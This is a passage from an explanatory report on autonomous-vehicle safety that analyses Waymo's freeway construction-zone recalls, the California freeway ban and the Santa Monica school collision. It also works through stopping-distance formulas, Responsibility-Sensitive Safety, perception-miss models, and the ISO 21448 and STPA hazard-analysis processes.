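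100 × *p* < 40

which is true whenever *p* is below 0.4. If the software puts the probability at 0.3, the expected cost of moving over is 30 and the car drives between the cones. Better perception could raise the probability to 0.5 and keep the car in its lane. So could a rule that raised the cost of entering a construction zone to 150, because 150 × 0.3 is 45. An engineer who read the log could fairly blame either number.

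Waymo has not published how its planner weighs such hazards, or which hazards the cars were avoiding. A learned planner may not contain explicit penalties at all. Still, moving into an apparently empty lane to avoid a real danger is often right on a freeway, and developers who taught the car to do so may have thought mainly about open lanes that had no traffic.

### Slowing down on suspicion

In an amended filing of 2 July, Waymo described the completed remedy. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them a more appropriate priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it "detects that it may be in a construction zone". In June, Waymo had mentioned only avoiding zones and detecting when a car was inside one. It may have added the slowdown later, or described the remedy in more detail once it was finished.

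This account of the earlier software is inferred from the slowdown. Waymo had already made an exception to its usual speeds for construction areas, according to the Sherwood News article on its speed policy, so its cars probably had a rule for zones they recognised. The new slowdown begins when a car merely suspects a zone, so the earlier rule probably required firmer recognition and left the target speed unchanged on a weaker suspicion. It is less likely that the cars already slowed on suspicion but too little, or that they did so only on city streets.

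If the inference is right, the earlier rule based the car's speed on a yes-or-no judgment about whether it had entered a construction zone, however uncertain that judgment was. A car that estimated a 60% chance that it had entered one could then drive as fast as a car that estimated a 0% chance.

A passenger's account is consistent with this. In *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade told CBS News that his Waymo drove through a construction zone in May while police chased it. He remembered signs and flashing lights, "and it sped up". The car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. A frightened passenger may misjudge speed, and Waymo has not released the car's data, but a car would accelerate like this if it had lost one reason to go slowly and not recognised another.

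Slowing down is more useful here than it was at the flooded road in San Antonio, because it makes any collision less severe and gives the car more time to detect a worker or a parked truck. But a car that mistakenly drops to 45 mph for a few stray cones on an open freeway becomes a hazard for the traffic behind it, so Waymo also had to decide how strong the evidence must be before the car slows down and how far its speed should fall. It has published neither figure.

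The remedy also included measures outside the driving software. Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones more reliably and gave remote assistance more ability to help a car that had entered one.

In its filing, Waymo dates the return to freeways to 25 June, four days before the last vehicle received the new software. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* also places it in July. The dates are compatible if Waymo started with a limited number of trips and expanded later. The filing is the better source for when the cars first returned.

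### Eleven more events

The second freeway recall, 26E086, covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, while the first covered only the fifth. Rivers reports eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

On 6 November, Waymo introduced a change intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to parts of the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones for construction. The phrase suggests that the change was meant to keep cars away from closures. If so, it depended on Waymo knowing where the closures were, and a crew can set out cones before an operator hears about them.

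The article also quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. It credits these words to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) but cites the recall filing for them, so they are almost certainly Waymo's. The explanation about other hazards in the June wording is gone, and "and" has replaced "and/or".

The June software may have corrected the ranking without fixing a recognition problem. That would fit the repair test's distinction, but there is little evidence for it. "Failing to avoid" could describe a planner that recognised the closure too late or one that gave it too little weight. According to The Straits Times, Waymo described the conditions as unusual and was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

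The June remedy did not eliminate the problem, and the number of events is not enough to determine how much it helped. Waymo listed 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But Waymo also considered "other events" in May that it did not list, and it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. By autumn the recalled fleet was larger, and Waymo had added freeway service in Austin. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate fell.

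Press accounts of the November events differ. The DMV told the Associated Press that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November and that the encounter with the Highway Patrol followed on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The construction zone was on Route 101 near Burlingame. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says the cars entered on three separate occasions, but other accounts of the DMV's statement treat the entries as one incident. The DMV's dates are the best available for both events.

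The events involving three cars on 5 November and three on 9 November were probably separate, because Waymo counts the period up to 6 November separately from the later date. If so, the Burlingame cars would be among the first eight, though Waymo has not confirmed this.

### The Highway Patrol traffic break

In a traffic break, a police car weaves across all the lanes with its lights on to slow the vehicles behind it. This opens a gap in the traffic so that people can, for example, clear debris or work on the road ahead. On 6 November, California Highway Patrol cars were doing this on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a Waymo car tried to get past. According to Rivers, it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that as well. Potter describes footage in which an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down.

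The car must have detected at least one of the police vehicles, because it tried to go around it, but it apparently did not recognize that they were running a traffic break. An ordinary overtaking rule treats a police car in a traffic break as a slow vehicle with free space beside it and an empty road ahead, so it favors overtaking more as the police clear the road.

As with closed lanes, the software needs a new category for moving roadblocks and a rule that uses it. A cruder rule, such as never overtaking a police car with its lights on, would have worked on Interstate 280, but it might leave a robotaxi stuck behind an officer who has stopped on the shoulder and wants traffic to pass.

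The June remedy may not have covered this case. Waymo said the software responded better to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", but a traffic break can happen anywhere on a freeway. If the improvement applied only in suspected construction zones, a car on an ordinary stretch of Interstate 280 would have behaved as before. Waymo has not said whether this explains the event.

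### California's ban

On 11 November, the DMV added a restriction to Waymo's permit that bars its driverless cars from operating or testing on any California freeway. The ban became public on 17 November. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides everywhere on the day the ban took effect, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The suspension also affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Waymo continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel and to carry passengers on city streets.

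CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the DMV's explanation that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective measures for the events in May. Before the ban is lifted, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV will then review the corrections.

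Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 incidents or in any of the closed-lane events in the second recall, and no public account contradicts this. The DMV's objection is about what could have happened. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, pointed to repeated entries into active zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", and called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".

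Both statements can be true. Eleven events without a collision are too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if each entry had a 20% chance of a collision, all 11 would avoid one about 9% of the time (0.8<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.09), assuming the events were independent. Cars that enter the same closure within a short time are not fully independent, so the evidence is even weaker. But the DMV has not published how close any of the cars came to a worker, and entering an empty part of a closure is much less dangerous than driving past people on foot.

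It is also unclear why there were no collisions. The cars may have detected and avoided workers and equipment after entering, as Waymo argued they did with children near school buses, or nobody may have been in the way. Waymo has not released data on the cars' speeds and their distances from workers, which would help to settle this.

The ban apparently remained in force on 30 November 2026, when Rivers reported that Waymo's freeway trips were still suspended and that the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

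## What speed is safe when the car cannot see or is unsure

How much a car should slow when it is unsure, for example about whether it is in a construction zone, depends on its stopping distance and how much of the road ahead it has detected to be clear.

### Stopping within the distance the car can see

A car travelling at speed *v* covers a distance *vt* during its reaction time *t*, and then *v*²/(2*b*) while it brakes at a constant rate *b*. Its stopping distance is therefore

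*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

If the car can see a distance *D* of clear road, the highest speed at which it can stop within that distance is

*v* = −*bt* + √(*b*²*t*² + 2*bD*)

Suppose a car can see 20 metres ahead, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². It can drive at up to about 29 mph and still stop within the distance it can see. On a slippery road where it brakes at only 3 m/s², the limit falls to about 21 mph. Braking at 6 m/s² is a reasonable assumption for a hard stop on a dry road. Waymo used 0.6 g, or about 5.9 m/s², in a 2023 illustration of how speed affects braking, though with a longer reaction time of 0.7 seconds.

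Suppose a child steps into the road 12 metres ahead of the car, which again reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s².

| Approach speed | Distance covered before the brakes act | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 6.4 m | Hits the child at about 15 mph |
| 17 mph | 3.8 m | 8.2 m | Stops about 3.4 m short |

The highest speed from which this car could stop in time is 21 mph. At 25 mph, only 4 mph faster, it hits the child at 15 mph. The faster car travels farther before it starts to brake, and it has more energy to lose because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

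A developer could add this limit to the planner's speed formula as another term in the minimum. Most of the other terms need a detected object, while this one needs only an estimate of how far the road is clear. The limit also reverses the planner's usual default by letting the car drive fast only where it has evidence that nothing is in the way.

The estimate has to reflect how far away the software can detect an obstacle, which may be much less than how far the camera can see. If the detector finds cows only within 20 metres, *D* is 20 metres on a road with cattle, even if the camera has a clear view for half a mile. The developer must also decide how reliable detection has to be, for example whether it is acceptable to miss one in a hundred children at 20 metres.

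### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In traffic, the sight-distance rule is stricter than necessary. A car following another at 60 mph cannot see much clear road, but the car ahead also needs some distance to stop.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) address this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* with a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. No car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car with others on every side cannot prevent them from hitting it. RSS therefore requires only that the car never cause a crash and that it be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

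RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility is limited, and it should avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, RSS considers a bad but plausible case. The front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car speeds up during its reaction time, then brakes relatively gently. The gap it needs is

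*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *at*)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the most the rear car may accelerate while it reacts, *b*<sub>min</sub> is the least it will then brake, and *b*<sub>max</sub> is the most the front car will brake. The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

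If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with *t* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> = 6 m/s² and *b*<sub>max</sub> = 8 m/s², the rear car may need 47 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe gap is 22 metres.

The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes works by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap. If the gap becomes too short, the car must brake by at least *b*<sub>min</sub> once its reaction time has passed, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car may not move until the gap is safe. The cars cannot collide during such an episode, and each one ends in a safe state, from which the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the reasoning for cars in a single lane with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

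RSS can treat each nearby vehicle separately. Each one limits how much the car may accelerate, and the car obeys the strictest limit.

### A speed for hidden people

The rule about limited visibility is harder to put into numbers because the car has to allow for someone it has not detected. The example below applies the same kind of reasoning to a child behind a parked van.

Suppose the child becomes visible and reaches the car's path *τ* seconds later. If the car is far enough away, it can stop. If it is very close, it will already have passed by the time the child reaches its path. The dangerous positions lie between the two. Ignoring the length of the car, there are no such positions if the stopping distance is at most *vτ*, which gives

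*v* ≤ 2*b*(*τ* − *t*)

With *b* = 6 m/s² and *t* = 0.5 s, the answer depends heavily on who might be behind the van:

| Assumed person | Time to reach the car's path | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking at 1.5 m/s, 3 m from the path | 2 s | 40 mph |
| Child running at 3 m/s, 3 m from the path | 1 s | 13 mph |
| Child running at 3 m/s, 1.5 m from the path | 0.5 s | 0 |

In the last case, the child reaches the car's path before the car has started to brake, so no speed above zero is completely safe. A car that always allowed for this case could not drive down a street of parked cars. Developers therefore have to decide which hidden people they can reasonably expect, and that decision should be different near a school.

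### IEEE 2846 and stated assumptions

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, requires developers to make such assumptions explicit. It covers models like RSS and lists, for common traffic situations, the properties of other road users that a model must set limits on, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake, how quickly others respond, and how fast a hidden pedestrian may be moving. It does not require a particular formula. According to *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), RSS was one of the contributions to the standard.

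A stated assumption also helps investigators after a crash. If a developer assumed that hidden pedestrians move at no more than 1.5 m/s and a car hits a running child, investigators can see that the assumption was wrong for that street. If the assumption was sound but the car drove faster than it allowed, they can look for a fault elsewhere.

Choosing the numbers also means balancing safety against traffic flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if *b*<sub>max</sub> were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In the example above, the gap would grow from 22 to 47 metres. They argue that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what every driver, human or robotic, may expect of others.

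### When the guarantee fails

The RSS proof holds only if its assumptions are true. Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops in 20 metres instead of 25, so the 22-metre gap is 5 metres too short. In the worst case the formula allows for, the rear car follows every rule and still hits the front car at about 17 mph.

The proof also fails if the car misjudges the scene. Oboril and colleagues count a perception error as relevant to safety when the distance the software perceives is more than RSS requires and the real distance is less. For example, if RSS requires 22 metres and the real gap is 18, but the software measures 25, the car will not brake. If the software misses the other vehicle, the perceived distance is effectively infinite.

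A planner can pass a formal check and still drive into something if it relies on a false assumption about other road users (a specification error) or a wrong distance (a perception error). *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites an extension called PURSS that takes uncertain perception into account. Such extensions can widen the safety margins when the software reports high uncertainty, but they cannot help when it reports a wrong value with low uncertainty.

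### The child hit near a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl running across a street in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, draws on video from the car and a school camera.

The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and turned into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A girl got out of the last one and ran across the road from between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The collision left the girl with minor injuries, and she walked to the curb. The car stopped almost immediately and stayed there until a remote agent directed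 it to the side of the road, unlike the Cruise car in San Francisco, which pulled over by itself with a pedestrian underneath.

Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also wrote that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

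Waymo does not name the model, but it is probably NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver with their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the conflict develops and is based on data from drivers who were watching the road. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), an independent survey, the modelled driver then brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum and can also steer.

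Waymo's claimed advantage is plausible. If the car reacted in 0.5 seconds and braked at 6 m/s², the girl appeared about 8 metres ahead of it. A driver who braked equally hard but took about a third of a second longer to react would have hit her at 14 mph. The Robot Report notes that the comparison is hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

However, Waymo designed its NIEON tests to be "responder-only", meaning that they compare how the car and the human respond after somebody else has created a conflict. If Waymo used the same method here, it assumed the human driver was also approaching at the car's speed of 17 mph. The result would show that the car reacted quickly, but not that it should have been driving at 17 mph.

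In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand, or taken another route, and so would not have needed a panic stop. He notes that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release the video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

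A rough calculation supports Koopman. With the same reaction time, braking and 8-metre distance, a car approaching at about 16 mph would have stopped just short of the girl. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone the car had just left, it would have stopped with almost a metre to spare. A slower car might also have missed her without stopping, because she was crossing from the car's left and had already passed most of its front when it hit her near the right headlight.

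A safe speed is easy to find after the fact, but it depends on where the girl appeared. If she had appeared 1.5 metres closer, a car at 15 mph would have hit her at about 6 mph, as the real one did at 17 mph. A fair rule therefore has to be one that the developers could have written beforehand. There was enough information for such a rule, since NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Driving at 12 mph instead of 17 adds about 11 seconds to a 200-metre block, which is a small delay outside a school at drop-off time.

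By the repair test, only a change to the rule could have helped. No sensor on the car could have seen the girl through the SUV, and Waymo reports that the software detected her at once. The car was already driving 8 mph below the limit, but Waymo has not said whether this was because of the school, the queue or the turn it had just made. It is therefore unclear whether the car had too weak a rule for such streets or none.

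NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to the school. It also covers how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, and what the car did after the impact. The agency asked how Waymo sets speeds in school zones and how its cars detect groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The collision was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

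The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March. The Straits Times mentioned the investigation in November 2026 but reported no outcome.

### Tesla's supervised system in poor visibility

Fog, dust and low sun shorten the distance at which a car can detect hazards, so the sight-distance formula applies directly. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four crashes in such conditions, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars and began as a preliminary evaluation, the first of two stages that can lead to a recall. NHTSA set out to examine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

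Failing to detect poor visibility would be an unusual perception error, because the software would misjudge how much its sensors can detect rather than misjudge an object. When glare hides part of the road in a camera image, the software may treat the lack of a visible pedestrian as evidence that the road is empty. If it recognises the glare but keeps its target speed, the error is in the rule that sets the speed.

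If the car relies on its supervising driver to catch hazards the software misses, the safe speed is lower, because a person takes longer to react than software. Suppose fog limits the view to 50 metres and the car can brake at 6 m/s². If the software detects the hazard and reacts in 0.5 seconds, the car can stop within that distance from about 48 mph. If the software misses the hazard and the driver needs 2 seconds to notice it and brake, the car can stop in time only from about 34 mph or less. Between 34 and 48 mph, even an attentive driver could not stop the car in time after the software missed the hazard.

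### How the harm from a missed hazard depends on speed and place

A missed detection causes a crash only if the car needed to react to the missed object. Oboril and colleagues estimate how often this happens by multiplying the rate of missed detections by the chance of being in a dangerous situation. They took that chance from drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, and counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead of a car was braking or the two were less than five seconds from colliding.

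| Speed | Share of driving | Time in a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h (50–62 mph) | 23% | 31% |
| 100–130 km/h (62–81 mph) | 64% | 18% |
| 130–180 km/h (81–112 mph) | 13% | 12% |

On average, about one in five serious misses would lead to a crash. To match the human rate of roughly one severe crash per 100,000 hours on those roads, the system could have no more than one serious miss per 20,000 hours.

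The dangerous share is highest at the lowest speeds, probably because drivers go slowly on a motorway when traffic is heavy. This does not mean fast driving is safer, because the model counts all severe crashes equally, even though a crash at 110 mph is worse than one at 60 mph. It also assumes that speed does not affect how often the software misses something, which is true only if the sensors can see further than the car's stopping distance.

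The researchers also tested an academic lidar detector, which missed a vehicle in about 12 frames per hour. In the model, this leads to a severe crash after about 0.4 hours. That figure is far too pessimistic for a commercial car because the detector used only lidar and the test data did not come from motorways. The model also treated each missed frame as a separate error, although a one-frame miss rarely matters.

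*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a later model that includes city driving. The model divides driving into fast and slow, with the boundary at 15 m/s (34 mph), and into intersections and the stretches between them. The perception software was then modeled as missing hazards in one setting at a time.

At high speed, missed hazards between intersections added more to the risk of a serious crash than missed hazards at intersections. At low speed, missed hazards at intersections added more to the risk of a minor crash. The researchers suggest that developers improve perception first for fast driving between intersections, then for fast driving through them.

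This ranking does not apply to pedestrians, because the model includes only crashes between cars and treats every crash below 34 mph as minor. A car can kill a child at 30 mph, so a slow street outside a school may deserve a higher priority than an open road.

Popov and colleagues also found that driving-policy failures, in which the car detects a hazard but responds wrongly, affected safety more than missed detections did. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each hazard, the probability of a serious crash over 9,100 hours was about 0.1%. With perfect perception but an unreliable driving policy, it was about 1.2%. The comparison is weak evidence about real cars, because the researchers chose the failure rates themselves and measured them differently for perception and policy. But it gives reason to doubt the earlier model by Oboril and colleagues, which left out planning errors on the ground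 that RSS could deal with them.

### The costs of slowing and stopping

A car that slowed whenever it was unsure would cause other problems, most directly rear-end crashes. Suppose a car at 30 mph brakes at 6 m/s² for an object that is not there, and the driver 10 metres behind needs 1.5 seconds to react. Even if that driver then brakes equally hard, the two cars collide with a difference in speed of about 20 mph. If the first car had slowed at 2 m/s², the driver behind could have avoided the collision.

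False alarms are most dangerous when they are long and cause hard braking. Oboril and colleagues calculate that at 130 km/h (81 mph), a one-second false alarm leads to a severe crash only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away. They conclude that on motorways, false alarms matter much less than missed vehicles. But they looked only at severe crashes, and a system that often brakes for nothing could still cause many minor ones. Uber programmed its one-second braking delay to avoid this kind of false alarm.

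Slow driving can also make other people behave less predictably. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that an overly defensive car confuses human drivers and blocks traffic, and they require RSS to be useful as well as safe.

Stopped cars can do harm even if nobody hits them. During the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that the cars delayed one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 of the Waymo cars. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so these figures are tentative. Waymo said that its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote assistance to confirm that they can go. The cars sent so many requests at once that some waited a long time for a response.

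Waiting for confirmation is sensible when one car reaches one dark traffic light. The rule failed because the outage left many cars waiting at once for confirmation from the same group of people.

### Slowing in proportion to doubt

A car that is unsure can slow a little at first, then more if it is still unsure. Suppose a car at 30 mph detects something 40 metres ahead that may be a person or a shadow. The car reacts in 0.5 seconds and can brake at up to 6 m/s².

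| First response | Time until it must brake hard | Distance from the object at that point | Speed at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 1.4 s | 22 m | 30 mph |
| Slow gently at 2 m/s² | 3.1 s | 8 m | 16 mph |

Slowing gently more than doubles the time the car has to decide, lets it examine the object from much closer, and warns the driver behind. If the object turns out after one second to be a shadow, the car has lost only about 4 mph.

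How much the car should slow depends on the possible harm as well as the probability. A 10% chance that an object ahead is a child justifies a large reduction in speed, though the same chance of a plastic bag would hardly matter. Near a school, the car could slow down before it detects anyone, because children are likely to be there.

The car should stop completely for some hazards, such as the flood water in San Antonio. Where stopping is dangerous, as on a freeway, it should leave the road while it still can. Developers also have to plan for situations that make the whole fleet unsure, for example by giving cars a safe way to cross an intersection without a remote agent's help when the traffic lights are out.

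The car also needs a rule for speeding up again. Unlike the Tesla in Culver City, a car under a sight-distance limit would speed up only as its software confirmed that more of the road was clear. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car could travel at about 29 mph with 20 metres of road confirmed clear, and about 43 mph with 40 metres.

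## Looking for unanticipated situations before release

A sight-distance rule slows a car in smoke only if its developers realised that smoke shortens the distance at which the car can detect obstacles. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, sets out a process for finding such oversights before release.

### Four groups of scenarios

The process sorts driving scenarios by whether the car handles them safely and whether the developers know about them.

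| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | A flooded 40 mph road, after the event in San Antonio | A pickup towed backwards at an angle, before the collisions in Phoenix |
| **Not hazardous** | A pedestrian at a marked crosswalk in daylight | A fallen tree that nobody tested, but for which the car stops anyway |

(The Phoenix entry is an assumption, since Waymo has not said what it had tested.)

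Developers try to shrink both the known and unknown groups of hazardous scenarios. When they discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from unknown to known, and when they fix the car's response, it stops being hazardous. The known hazardous group may therefore grow for a while during a successful search. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) explains that the process does not include searching for unknown scenarios that the car already handles.

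A scenario can also go from safe to hazardous, as apparently happened with stopped school buses after Waymo's August 2025 software release. Becker and colleagues warn that developers may have to restart their search after changing a design, because a fix can create new hazards.

### The ISO 21448 process on a smoky road

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a public draft of the standard, has a clause for each step, and developers go back to earlier steps as they learn more. In the invented example below, a driverless car is travelling on an unlit 65 mph highway at night. Wildfire smoke drifts across the road, and a pickup with its lights off has stopped in the smoke.

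The developer first specifies where and when the car will drive, its driving policy, and its sensors and their known limits. Becker and colleagues point out that the equivalent description under ISO 26262 can leave the choice of sensors open. For a SOTIF analysis, the developer needs to name them, because cameras and radar have trouble in different conditions. This car has cameras, radar and lidar. Its specification sets lower speeds for rain and fog but does not cover smoke.

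Next, the developer identifies hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, without yet looking for their causes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest using guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to find dangerous departures from the intended behaviour, such as no braking or less braking than necessary. Here, the hazardous behaviour is holding 65 mph in smoke where the car can detect a stopped vehicle from only 40 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 85 metres to stop, so it hits the pickup at about 52 mph. A hazard needs further analysis if it could injure somebody and people could not easily control it. This one qualifies because nobody in the car is there to brake.

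The developer also sets an acceptance criterion, which ISO defines as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". It could be a maximum rate, such as one serious crash of this type per billion miles. If a car meets thick smoke once every 10 million miles, and one smoke bank in 50 hides a stopped vehicle, the car would encounter a hidden vehicle once every 500 million miles. It could hit half of those vehicles and still meet the criterion. A single wildfire could also put many cars from the same fleet in smoke on the same night.

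A criterion for the car's behaviour would work better here. It would require the car, in smoke of any density, to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it detects 99% of dark, stationary vehicles. If that distance is 40 metres, the highest acceptable speed is about 43 mph.

The developer looks for causes only after that. According to Becker and colleagues, analysts can start from the known limits of each component or from difficult conditions and foreseeable misuse.

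| | In the smoke example |
|---|---|
| Insufficiency of specification, vehicle level | The rule for slowing down covers rain and fog but not smoke |
| Insufficiency of specification, element level | Nobody required the perception software to report how far away it can detect a dark vehicle |
| Performance insufficiency | The lidar software filters out reflections from the smoke as noise, along with faint ones from the pickup |
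| Triggering conditions | Thick smoke, darkness and an unlit pickup |

The radar can measure through the smoke, but its software discounts stationary objects, as in the Culver City crash. Under the repair test, using the radar better might prevent the crash without a new rule. If the sensors could not detect the pickup in time, the developer would need both repairs, because measuring the detection distance has no effect until a rule uses it.

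The developer now judges the car's response against the acceptance criterion. The car fails, so the developer has to modify it or restrict where it drives. Possible measures include:

- Estimate the distance at which the car could detect a dark vehicle, and limit its speed accordingly. To slow gently to 43 mph at 2 m/s², the car would have to start about 120 metres before the smoke.
- Let the radar trigger braking for stationary objects when the cameras and lidar can see little. This would cause more false alarms, at a time when drivers behind can also see little.
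- Use fire and air-quality reports to keep cars off highways near active fires. This works only if a report arrives before the car reaches the smoke.

The developer verifies the changes by testing the sensors, the planner and the whole car in the known hazardous scenarios, varying the density of the smoke and the position of the pickup. Becker and colleagues cite a recommendation to favour the harder variations. They also warn that a car can pass a test for the wrong reason, such as by following the correct lane markings by chance. Similarly, a car that slows because it mistakes thick smoke for a wall might still enter thinner smoke at full speed.

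Validation then uses long road tests, random inputs and simulation to look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed. *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, the industry association ASAM's commentary on an earlier draft, notes that the standard does not explain how to combine simulation, test tracks and road driving, even though combining them is crucial.

If the remaining risk is acceptable, the developer can release the car and monitor it in operation. If a new hazard is found on the road, the developer returns to the earlier steps. ISO's draft also covers remote assistance where it can affect safety, so the process includes mistakes like the agent's "No" at the school bus in Austin.

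### STPA and the dangers of a correct stop

A team that examines one component at a time may never consider whether slowing down is safe. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the system's actions instead.

Analysts first choose the losses they want to prevent, such as a crash, and identify the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they consider when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too short or too long a time. In the smoke example, the command "slow down" could be unsafe in at least five ways.

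| Command "slow down" | Unsafe result |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The car enters thick smoke at 65 mph |
| Given | The car brakes hard for a harmless wisp of smoke with a truck close behind |
| Given too late | The car starts to slow only once it is inside the smoke |
| Ended too soon | The car speeds up in a clear gap between two banks of smoke |
| Held too long | The car comes to a standstill in the smoke, where drivers behind cannot see it |

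A car without a broken part could do any of these things. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers consider how each component could fail, might reveal the first by considering a failed sensor. It would be less likely to reveal the last, in which the sensors work, the software correctly determines that visibility is too limited, and the car follows its rule to stop. The rule is unsafe because it does not account for where the car will stop.

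The analysts next look for reasons a controller might give an unsafe command, such as an incorrect model of the road, late feedback or conflicting rules. They then write requirements to prevent such commands. In this case, the car must not speed up until it has detected enough clear road, and it should leave the highway before reaching the smoke if it can.

STPA might also have exposed the conflict between Waymo's school-bus rules. An analyst considering when the command "move off" would be unsafe would soon think of a bus with its stop arm out. The analyst could then ask why the car might move anyway, and so find the rule against impeding priority vehicles. This is easier to see in hindsight, and Waymo has not said whether it used STPA.

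The method does not produce probabilities, and its results depend on the circumstances the analysts consider. If nobody thinks of smoke, the table above will not include it, but the analysts may still find the more general danger of a car driving too fast to stop within its sensors' range.

### NHTSA's study of a highway system

Becker and colleagues did their study for NHTSA at the Volpe Center, the US transport department's research centre. They applied the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448 to an imaginary Level 3 ADS for divided highways. The system used cameras, radar, GPS and maps, and could drive at up to about 80 mph. They examined how it kept to its lane and changed lanes, but not how it controlled its speed.

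Using STPA with six prompts for each command, they identified four hazards at vehicle level:

- leaving the lane or road
- changing into an occupied lane
- failing to complete a lane change
- interfering with a more important safety system

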